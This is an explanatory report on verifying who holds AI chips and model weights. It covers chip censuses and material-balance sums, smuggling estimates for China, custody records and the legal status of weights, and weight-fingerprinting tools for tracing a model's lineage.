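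A match can settle a narrower dispute. In the example of the borrower who sold 500 pledged chips to a university, the lender might need to prove that the university's chips were the ones in its loan documents. Signed replies could prove this if the documents listed the individual chips. The university could have run the same test before paying, but all 500 chips would have passed despite the lender's lien.

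## How can missing holdings be estimated?

Officials can use a registry to check only the chips recorded in it, and any new registry would start with a large backlog. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), 660,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one H100) were about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million. Officials would have to estimate the unregistered stock (chips with no current entry) from records kept for other purposes.

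### Rebuilding the stock from sales records

The best starting point is the chip designer's sales ledger, because it records nearly every chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a "census" of existing chips based on chip makers' records and any government registries. The paper is about flexHEGs, proposed security processors that would sit beside AI chips and prove to outsiders what the chips had done. Older chips would lack these processors, so governments would need another way to find them. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find most of them fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority in a limited number of large data centres.

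A census would follow the chips from the designer to the server makers, the distributors and the last buyer on record. That buyer would have to show the chips or name the next holder. Suppose a designer has sold a million chips. Holders can show 930,000, and certificates cover another 20,000 that recyclers destroyed. The remaining 50,000 might include smuggled chips and chips that a university threw away without telling anyone.

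*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would compare several years of sales records with registers that governments submit. Each government would list every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and update the list at least every 90 days. The main text allows 120 days for the first register, but an appendix gives a longer timeline, in which officials are expected to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years.

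### Customs, accounts, power and heat

Customs data can show that goods are taking an unusual route. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Nikkei Asia analysis in which shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. Converting such values into numbers of chips requires a guess about price. If a country imported $2.4 billion of eight-chip servers, it would have received 64,000 chips at $300,000 per server, but 48,000 at $400,000.

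Company accounts provide weaker evidence. Grunewald and Fist argue that Southeast Asia was unlikely to need all the chips behind NVIDIA's Singapore revenue, since founders started only 300 AI companies in the region between 2013 and 2024, fewer than in Germany. This is grounds for suspicion, but the Singapore revenue figure is based on where NVIDIA sent the bills, not necessarily where the chips went. The short-seller Culper Research has alleged that China drove more than 20% of NVIDIA's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Culper stood to gain from a fall in NVIDIA's share price, and its figure combines illegal diversion with sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries.

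Electricity use gives an estimate that doesn't depend on sales records. At about 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a 30-megawatt site could be running 30,000 of them. But some or all of that power could be going to ordinary computers, and the site could also be storing thousands of accelerators that aren't plugged in. Satellites can detect the heat from large sites and see their power lines. Aluminium smelters use similar amounts of power, so the draft agreement suggests inspecting all of them in case one conceals a data centre.

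The draft also rates how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors. These ratings are its authors' judgements, not test results.

| Method | Cluster of 10,000 H100s | Cluster of 1,000 | Cluster of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
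| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, have less confidence in satellite images and treat them as a supplement to more robust methods. They also distinguish finding hidden data centres from accounting for how known ones are used. Satellites can help find hidden data centres, but someone still has to go inside to count the chips.

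### What if a government falsifies the records?

Aarne and Petrie admit it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists, partly because governments may be able to get companies to falsify their records. They still expect a census to reduce unexplained computing power to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards. That may be right for companies that report honestly, but they don't test this expectation against a government hiding chips.

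The draft agreement likewise concedes that its register may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. It would then rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. It also argues that even a classified project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels.

This argument works best for imported chips, because a government can rewrite its own customs records but not a foreign supplier's sales records. It is weaker for chips made domestically, since the same government may control the factory, the buyer and the customs office. Outsiders then have to estimate production from its inputs. Grunewald and Fist did this for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Reports suggested that TSMC had made between 2 and 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a chip) for Huawei. With two dies per chip and 75% of chips surviving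 packaging, Huawei could have made between 750,000 and 1.125 million chips.

### Does the stock balance?

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check whether any uranium or plutonium is missing from a site. They calculate

missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − losses − physical count

and call the result "material unaccounted for". The same sum works for chips, provided that every figure covers the same period and someone accounts for goods in transit on the day of the count.

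The table shows a year in an invented country. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in each figure.

| Item | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Receipts from imports and local factories | 60,000 | 400 |
| Shipments abroad | 12,000 | 240 |
| Losses, including scrapped chips | 3,000 | 180 |
| Expected stock | 245,000 | 1,118 |
| Physical count | 238,500 | 1,000 |
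| Missing | 6,500 | 1,500 |

If the mistakes are independent, they partly cancel out, so the error in the last line is smaller than their sum:

√(1,000² + 400² + 240² + 180² + 1,000²) = 1,500.

Honest bookkeeping would leave a gap of less than 3,000 chips (two standard errors) about 95% of the time. A gap of 6,500 is more than four standard errors, so ordinary mistakes are very unlikely to explain it. The true number missing is probably between 3,500 and 9,500.

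If the inspectors had counted 243,000 chips, the gap would have been 2,000, which could easily be a bookkeeping error. A thief could therefore take 2,000 chips a year without any year's balance looking suspicious. But if each year's balance starts from the previous year's count, the inspectors can add up the gaps. After five years the total would be 10,000, with a standard error of about 1,800, because the errors in the intermediate counts cancel out.

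The calculation is less reliable if many mistakes go in the same direction. If importers recorded 1,625 four-chip servers as eight-chip servers, the receipts would include 6,500 nonexistent chips, which would explain the whole gap without any theft. False reports of scrapping would instead hide a theft, which is why the draft agreement would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

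A government could also close the gap by reporting receipts of 53,500 instead of 60,000, though foreign suppliers' records might reveal this. Those records would not reveal a stockpile of 20,000 locally made chips, and leaving that stockpile out of both the opening stock and the final count would not change the balance.

The gap between the chips a company imports and those found at its sites can be large. Epoch AI quotes a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs since its founding in 2023, while NVIDIA had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, far too many to be a clerical error. But the comparison leaves out lawful resales and chips still in boxes, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of the missing GPUs.

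### How many entries should an inspector check?

Counting every chip in a country would be slow, so inspectors would usually check a sample. Suppose that a fraction f of a register's entries is false, meaning that the listed holder doesn't have the chip. Each randomly chosen entry has a probability of 1 − f of being true. The probability that n checks find at least one false entry is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

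If 1% of the entries in a register are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks is the same whether the register has 245,000 entries or 10 million. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 chips, and detecting a smaller loss takes more checks. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips needs about 730 checks in a register of 245,000 entries and about 7,300 in a register of 2.45 million.

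If all 300 checks succeed, the inspector can be reasonably confident that less than 1% of the register is false. In the invented country, as many as 2,450 chips could still be missing.

Aarne and Petrie apply the same formula to factory inspections. If inspectors thoroughly tested one in every 1,000 finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. In the footnote with this example, Aarne and Petrie mislabel the formula as the probability of catching none, but the 63% is correct.

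The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a false entry. If good replicas fool the inspector half the time, the chance of detecting a 1% problem with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. It also assumes that the checks are independent. An inspector might save time by examining all 288 chips in four randomly chosen racks. If every chip is missing from 1% of the racks and none from the rest, those 288 checks are equivalent to only four, with a 4% chance of finding anything.

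An inspector who checks a sample of entries from the register can discover that listed chips are missing, but even a perfect sample cannot reveal chips that were never listed. To find those, the inspector has to choose racks at random in a data centre and look up the serial numbers of their chips in the register. This can reveal unlisted chips in buildings that the inspector knows about, but not in a building that nobody has declared.

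### Estimating what is on neither list

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two lists of chips, the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of chips on both and N is the estimated total.

Suppose a manufacturer's warranty records list 4,000 chips in a country, and inspectors have separately read the serial numbers of 3,000. If 1,200 chips are on both lists, the warranty records include 40% of the chips the inspectors found. If they also include 40% of all the chips in the country, the total is 4,000 × 3,000 / 1,200 = 10,000. The two lists contain 5,800 different chips between them, so about 4,200 are on neither.

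That assumption requires the lists to be independent. Being on one list must not change a chip's chance of being on the other. Smugglers deliberately break this assumption. If a smuggler has another 5,000 chips, keeps inspectors away and never makes a warranty claim, none of those chips will be on either list. The formula will still give 10,000, although the true total is 15,000. The usual margin of error, about 370 chips either way, would not reveal the problem, because it only allows for chance in which chips get counted.

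Concealment can also make the estimate too high. If someone has changed the serial numbers on half of the 1,200 matching chips, the lists will appear to share only 600, and the formula will give 20,000. Two-list estimates are therefore more useful for estimating how many chips honest owners forgot to register than how many were smuggled.

### How many chips have smugglers taken into China?

Researchers who estimate smuggling have no complete list of cases to sample, so they extrapolate from known cases and guess how many they are missing. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

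Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In the first, many small vendors buy through shell companies. News reports had identified about 70 sellers, so the model used a range of 38 to 150, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% probability to the first route alone, 20% to both together, and 5% to the chance that the whole approach was wrong. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from these ranges many times to see how widely the totals vary.

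An estimate of smuggled chips depends heavily on how many each vendor sells. Seventy vendors selling 17 chips a month each would sell about 14,000 a year, while at 1,000 a month each they would sell 840,000. Reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, which would push an average based on news stories too high, but the most professional smugglers may avoid reporters.

As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, or roughly 100,000. But some listings may have been fake, and different sellers may have been offering the same chips. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and say their model probably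 understates the difficulty of smuggling because they concentrated on ways it could succeed.

NVIDIA's public objections have been much more general. In May 2025, a month before the paper appeared, Huang said he saw no evidence of diversion (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Fortune reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson dismissed the AI company Anthropic's smuggling stories as "tall tales". Neither statement addresses the CNAS model. Huang repeated in November 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and Warren's letter contrasts this with the Justice Department's smuggling cases. Those cases are good evidence against a blanket denial, but they don't show that 140,000 is the right number.

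Epoch AI published a later estimate in April 2026, covering smuggling through the end of 2025. It calculated the total in two ways, one starting from chips that had allegedly gone missing outside China and the other from sales inside China.

The known diversion cases added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, made up almost 90% of that total, and neither had been proven in court. Epoch AI discounted the cases for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25% of the total, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gave a plausible range of 10% to 80% in the main text, but 10% to 60% in a note. Without the discount for false or exaggerated allegations, the known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents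 at an 80% detection rate and 2.8 million at 10%. After all adjustments, Epoch AI's median estimate was 530,000.

The calculation from sales inside China gave 700,000. It used the CNAS figures for vendors and sales, with higher limits for part of 2025, and added an allowance for chips that end users smuggled in without a vendor. Epoch AI combined the two results into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It couldn't use the two-list formula because nobody knows how many chips appear in both sets of cases. For example, servers that reporters saw on sale in China may be among those in the Super Micro indictment.

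The table also includes an April 2025 estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's comparison. The figures in brackets are 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
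| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents are higher partly because it assumed smugglers carried newer, faster chips. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reused some of the CNAS inputs, so a mistake about the number of vendors could affect all three. Epoch AI's combined range may also be too narrow, because averaging two calculations reduces uncertainty only to the extent that their errors are independent.

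The evidence for large-scale smuggling is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a census based on recorded sales to China would have missed them. NVIDIA's records would list many of these chips as sales to companies elsewhere in Asia. A worldwide census would probably first show a shortage at those companies rather than a surplus in China.

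## What can records show about who holds model weights?

Every chip in a country came from a factory or another holder, so inspectors can check the country's stock of chips against records of production and transfers. Anyone with access to model weights can copy them, so records of weights have to cover permissions and copying as well as transfers. Those records depend on whoever runs the computers to log all three.

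Suppose a developer has 12 logged copies of a model: four on its own clusters, two in backups, five at a cloud company that runs the model for customers, and one at an outside testing firm. A custody record for the model might have these fields.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and version | Release 3.2 | Distinguishes the model from earlier and later ones |
| Parent model | Release 3.0 | Links the model to the one it was derived from |
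| Hash of each file | A 64-character code | Lets a holder check that a file is unchanged |
| Authorised holders | Developer, cloud company, testing firm | Shows who has permission to keep a copy |
| Storage sites | Twelve named storage systems | Tells an investigator which machines to examine |
| Access and copying events | Account, time and amount of data read | Helps to date a leak and find its source |
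| Licence | May serve customers, may not pass on copies | Shows what each holder may do |
| Status | In use, deleted or published | Shows whether secrecy still matters |

The access log is the field most likely to reveal a theft, because large models take time to copy. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two hours and 13 minutes, which gives a monitoring program a fair chance to raise an alarm. A thief who used only 1% of the connection would need about nine days, but the transfer might look like ordinary traffic.

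### A hash identifies a file, not a model

Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so if the testing firm's copy has the hash that the developer recorded, the firm knows it has exactly the released version.

A hash is much less useful than a serial number for counting holders. Two H100s have different serial numbers, but every exact copy of a model has the same hashes. The developer could give each holder's copy a different hash by slightly changing a few unimportant weights. A leaked file's hash would then match only one holder's copy, as long as nobody had altered the file.

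Weight files are easy to alter. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and engineers who want to run the model on cheaper hardware round the weights to lower precision, which is called quantisation. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 0.7 and one of −0.2846 becomes −0.3. The rounding changes every weight file, and therefore every file's hash, but the model usually still works, with slightly worse answers.

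*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, with the original. The 4-bit file takes up 4.4 GB, while a model of that size normally takes about 15 GB. On a scale from 0 (weights with nothing in common) to 1 (weights with the same pattern), the two versions scored 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Comparing only the hashes would have found no match in either case.

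In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised version of an older Mistral model. Searching for the hashes of the full-precision files would not have found the leaked copy. Mensch said it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise copies of its model.

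A registry could accept an entry for each converted version of a model's weights, with that version's hashes and a link to its parent. Honest engineers would file these entries, but a thief wouldn't. Tests that compare the weights themselves can often connect an unregistered version to its parent, though they don't show who else has a copy.

### What does a developer own?

The cloud company in the example owns the drives that hold its five copies, and it possesses those copies lawfully, but it doesn't own the rights in the model. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), no single intellectual property right covers a whole AI system. In the United States, copyright can protect code that people wrote, and patents can protect eligible methods, but the guide places model weights under trade secret law.

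American law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Access lists and logs are evidence of those steps, so even an incomplete custody record is useful in court. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) describes weights as trade secrets, though it notes that Meta publishes some of its own. Baake (2026) reports in *Protecting AI As a Trade Secret Can Create a ‘Goldilocks’ Problem* that courts increasingly have to decide whether AI models qualify.

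Trade secrecy doesn't stop a competitor from independently training a similar model, and it ends once the weights are public. Under the federal statute, someone who merely has a licence to a trade secret is also an "owner", so a registry should record the rights holder and the licensees in separate fields.

Copyright would suit developers better than contracts because it binds people who never signed one. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely not copyrightable. Copyright protects expression, and weights can be seen as a purely functional procedure for turning inputs into outputs. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, agrees that weights are functional and regards their exclusion as a deliberate limit in the law. He adds that companies have still used other means to gain exclusive control of what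 their models have learned.

A developer could argue that copyright covers its model's weights because its staff chose the training data, the model's design and the training settings, and because copyright protects ordinary computer programs even though they are functional. This argument has some force, but an optimisation program sets the individual weights, and nobody chooses them for expressive reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* raises the possibility that the European Union's special right in databases might protect weights instead. That claim also looks difficult, because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others.

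Two first-instance rulings from November 2025 considered whether model weights contain copies of the works used in training. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they didn't store Getty's photographs. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. Neither decision settled whether a developer has copyright in its own weights.

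### Licences, sales and insolvency

A developer can transfer its rights to the weights outright, which lawyers call an assignment, or keep them and grant a licence. A licence can give someone else a new copy without changing who owns the rights. If the buyer in an assignment already has a copy, ownership of the rights changes without any file being moved. The seller may also still have its old copies, and the record should continue to list it as a holder unless the contract requires it to delete them.

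How well a licence protects weights depends on contract law. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence for weights. Henderson and Lemley are more sceptical, because a contract generally binds only its parties, so a stranger who gets the file from a disloyal licensee isn't bound by the licence. American courts may also refuse to enforce some terms even against a licensee, on the ground that a state's contract law can't recreate a copyright that federal law withholds. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but that none had sought damages or an injunction, so courts had had little chance to decide whether such terms are enforceable.

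Acquisitions can leave a custody record almost unchanged. If a company buys all of a developer's shares, the developer remains the same legal person and keeps its rights, and only the beneficial owner changes. If the buyer takes selected assets instead, the developer has to assign its rights in them and may need permission to transfer anything it licensed from others. Some deals involve neither a share purchase nor an asset sale. In August 2024, the chatbot company Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology, and its founders joined Google. Character.AI remained a separate company, so company registers would not have shown a new holder.

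An acquisition can also change who has to answer a legal claim. Written Description recounts how OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued Pathway Medical and Doximity for allegedly extracting the confidential instructions OpenEvidence gives its model. Doximity then bought Pathway, and the case continued against Doximity alone. The same could happen in a dispute over leaked weights rather than instructions.

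In an American bankruptcy, the trustee can usually sell the developer's trade secrets along with its other assets. If the trustee rejects a licence the developer granted, the Bankruptcy Code generally lets the licensee keep using the trade secret as long as it keeps paying. The cloud company in the example could probably keep running the model from its five copies even if someone else bought the rights. A lender that repossessed the developer's servers with the weights still on the drives would have a copy, but probably no right to use it.

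These rules came from disputes over ordinary inventions and software, and it is uncertain how well they apply to weights. In practice, if nobody pays for security during the bankruptcy and the weights leak, the buyer may pay for weights that are no longer secret.

### Copies that nobody logged

A custody record can show who was authorised to have the weights and which copies somebody logged, but not whether other copies exist. If a record lists 12 copies, finding all 12 in place confirms those entries but doesn't rule out an unlogged thirteenth copy.

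In 2023, Meta lost track of who held the weights of its language model LLaMA. It had offered them to researchers who applied for access, so it had a list of the people it had approved. About a week after the release, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta's list might have helped to narrow down who leaked them, but not to find out who downloaded them. Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that fetched the files. The request relied on copyright law, which may not cover weights, and removing the program did not affect copies people already had.

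After a theft of model weights, the record is mainly evidence of what happened in the past. A log might show that an employee's account read the entire weights file at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Even if police recovered the employee's drive and returned it, and a court ordered the employee to stop using the model, the developer still wouldn't know whether the employee had already uploaded the weights.

Deletion certificates have the same weakness. When the cloud company's contract ends, it might certify that it has erased its five copies, and the record would go from 12 to seven. An auditor can check that the named drives are empty, but not that the company has no sixth copy on a drive it didn't name. The certificate does add liability for lying. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with its users' facial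 data, and to confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. Managers of an honest company would take the risk of a perjury charge much more seriously than a thief would.

Encryption can make a certificate of deletion more convincing. The developer encrypts every copy of the weights and keeps the key in a security device that logs each use. When the contract ends, the developer destroys the key, and every encrypted copy becomes useless, including copies the developer doesn't know about. But the cloud company's servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an operator who saved the decrypted weights would have a copy that works without the key.

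Custody records lose most of their purpose once a developer has published its weights. The developer can take the files down, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can still record the date, version, hashes and licence, which may matter in a dispute over what it released and on what terms.

### Would a model registry list the holders?

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a confidential registry of the most advanced models. A developer would have to register a model before deploying it publicly and then review the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the developer, the model's size and design, the computing power and data used in training, the results of safety tests, whether the weights were open, and how the developer protected them. Developers that failed to register would pay a percentage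 of their annual turnover. Business customers would have to check that any model they used was registered.

The proposed entry has no field for who holds copies. McKernon and colleagues wanted to ask only for information that regulators clearly needed, partly because developers worry about leaks of sensitive data. A list of every site that stores a valuable model would interest thieves. Without such a field, though, a regulator could learn how well a developer guards its weights but not that a cloud company has five copies of them. Registration before public deployment would also miss a model that a developer used only internally.

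The rule for customers might be more useful against theft than the entry. A company that had stolen a model could still use it in secret, but to sell access it would have to register the model under a false description or find customers who didn't check.

Existing filing requirements, as McKernon and colleagues summarised them in 2024, don't include a list of holders either. China requires providers of certain algorithms, including ones that generate content, to submit a self-assessment and basic facts such as the provider's name and the field of use. China's main concern is the algorithms' effect on public opinion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register, and McKernon and colleagues describe the resulting register as primarily a contact directory. The Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models to document the licence and distribution methods. This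 documentation might show that a cloud company distributes the model, but it doesn't list the copies. Of the national measures in the 2024 summary, only a 2023 US executive order covered ownership of weights.

### The short history of 4E091

The United States briefly had an export classification for model weights, 4E091, that could have produced a partial list of foreign holders. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it in January 2025 as part of its AI diffusion framework. It would have been the first U.S. export control on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

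The bureau singled out weights because a model's design and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than the weights are to train again. The 2025 framework required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, with an exception for certain companies based in the United States and allied countries. It also set security conditions for storing weights in riskier places. Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet without a new licence, because the framework controlled where copies of the weights were stored.

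4E091 exempted open-weight models and smaller closed ones. But as the law firm King & Spalding explains, it covered some weights produced outside the United States if the developer had trained them on advanced chips made with American technology.

Each licence application would have named a recipient and a destination, so the bureau would have learned about some authorised copies abroad. It would have learned much less about copies that stayed in the United States or moved under the exception, and nothing from thieves, who would not have applied. Even so, a licence requirement lets prosecutors charge a company that knowingly sends weights abroad without a licence.

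Companies were to start complying with the framework on 15 May 2025, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). On 13 May, the bureau announced that it would rescind the framework and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The classification, 4E091, nevertheless stayed in the regulations until a rule effective on 19 November 2026 removed it, along with the provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight. The Vanguard USA quotes the new rule as stating that the old one "has never been enforced", so 4E091 probably left few licence records, if any.

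### Models without parents

The exemption for open weights was sensible, since nobody can license downloads that have already happened. For those models, it is more practical to record which later models developers made from them. The largest attempt is on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Each model's page has a field where the uploader can name the parent, or "base model".

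The field for naming a model's parent is optional, and Hugging Face doesn't verify it. Horwitz and colleagues mapped the relationships between models on the site and found that more than 60% of the models have no documented parent, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Horwitz and colleagues had to inspect the largest groups of related models by hand to fill in missing values. Hugging Face has also asked volunteers to propose additions.

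A blank field isn't always an omission, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to name. A filled-in field may also be wrong or incomplete, especially for a merged model, which combines the weights of several others. The 60% figure therefore measures missing documentation, not how many uploaders are hiding something. But with so many fields blank, hiding is easy, because a leaked model uploaded under a new name with no parent listed would have a page that looked like most others.

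## Can tests on a model reveal where its weights came from?

When a model's page lists no parent model, an investigator can still test the model itself. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI tested Pangu Pro MoE, a language model from the Chinese company Huawei. As Bin Adil and Aamir recount, the group measured how much the values of certain weights varied within each layer, or stage of the model's computation. The pattern across layers correlated at 0.927 with that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

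HonestAGI compared weights. Other tests compare two models' answers to the same questions, or look for a mark that the developer planted before release. An investigator has to allow for changes made after the copying, such as quantisation, merging, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and pruning (removing weights or setting them to zero). A competitor can also use distillation, which means training a new model (the student) to imitate the answers of an existing one (the teacher) without copying its weights.

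| | Comparing weights | Comparing answers | Planted mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Both models' weights | The original model, and answers from the suspect | Answers from the suspect, and a mark planted in advance |
| After fine-tuning | Usually works, but weakens with heavy retraining | Usually works | Depends on the mark |
| After merging | Works, and can sometimes recover the proportions | Often works | Depends on the marked model's share |
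| After pruning | Works unless pruning is extreme | Less evidence | Some marks disappear |
| At lower precision | Works | Works, but may confuse copies with close relatives | Some marks disappear |
| After distillation | Finds nothing | May find a match | May find a match |

### How modelDNA compares weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, needs only a sample of each model's weights. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large table of weights. The table's size, function and layer determine where the blocks are, so the program reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. It downloads 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model, which takes about two minutes.

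The program then makes four comparisons. It compares the spread of the weights in each layer, as HonestAGI did, and some short lists of numbers that the model uses to scale its signals. It also compares the sampled weights directly, position by position, and the tables' largest singular values, which measure how strongly a table stretches its input. Reordering a table's rows and columns doesn't change these values.

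A formula turns the four results into a probability that the suspect descends from one of 37 reference models. The program reports a match at 0.90 or above and treats anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 as inconclusive. If it can't make one of the comparisons, it fills in the average result for unrelated models, so that missing data doesn't look like a match.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent from eight candidates every time. The weakest true match scored 0.943, and the strongest of 107 false pairings scored 0.660. Even if all 107 pairings had been independent, finding no false alarms among them would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.8%.

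The scored test excluded the model SOLAR-10.7B because its developer had expanded the parent model from 32 layers to 48. The program reported no match, although SOLAR is descended from that parent. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out descent when a developer has changed the number of layers.

### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents. If the samples from the parents are x₁, x₂ and so on, the sample from the merged model is approximately

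y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …,

where the α's are the proportions. Least squares finds the proportions that make the squared differences between the two sides as small as possible.

The calculation is unstable at first, because the parents are usually fine-tuned versions of the same base model and their weights are almost identical. Very different proportions then fit about equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir fix this by requiring the proportions to add up to 1, which lets them subtract the base model, x₀, from everything:

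y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Only the changes from fine-tuning are left, and those usually differ a great deal between parents.

For example, suppose two weights are 0.50 and −0.20 in the base. Parent A has 0.52 and −0.20, parent B has 0.50 and −0.17, and the merged model has 0.512 and −0.188. Subtracting the base leaves changes of (0.02, 0) for A, (0, 0.03) for B and (0.012, 0.012) for the merged model. A's share is 0.012 / 0.02 = 60%, and B's is 0.012 / 0.03 = 40%. The real calculation works the same way but uses about 500,000 weights at a time.

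modelDNA performed well on published merges. Monarch-7B combines three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In NeuralPipe-7B, the proportions of two parent models change from layer to layer. For the attention weights, which help the model relate words to one another, the recovered proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones.

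Even so, modelDNA did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge. Adding a second parent always improves the fit a little, even for a model that isn't a merge, and the improvement can reach about 25% by chance, so the program requires at least 30%. The improvement was 78% for NeuralPipe-7B but only 22% for Monarch-7B, partly because Monarch-7B's maker had used a method that randomly drops some of the parents' changes.

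The answer also depends on the list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch-7B, and the program correctly gave Monarch-7B a share of 100% when it was on the list. When the list included earlier ancestors but not Monarch-7B, the program gave one of them 44%, which doesn't match any recipe that anyone used.

### Descendants and imitators

A thief can defeat a position-by-position comparison of weights by shuffling the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) proposes a test that shuffling doesn't affect. It works on models built from residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Most language models are built this way.

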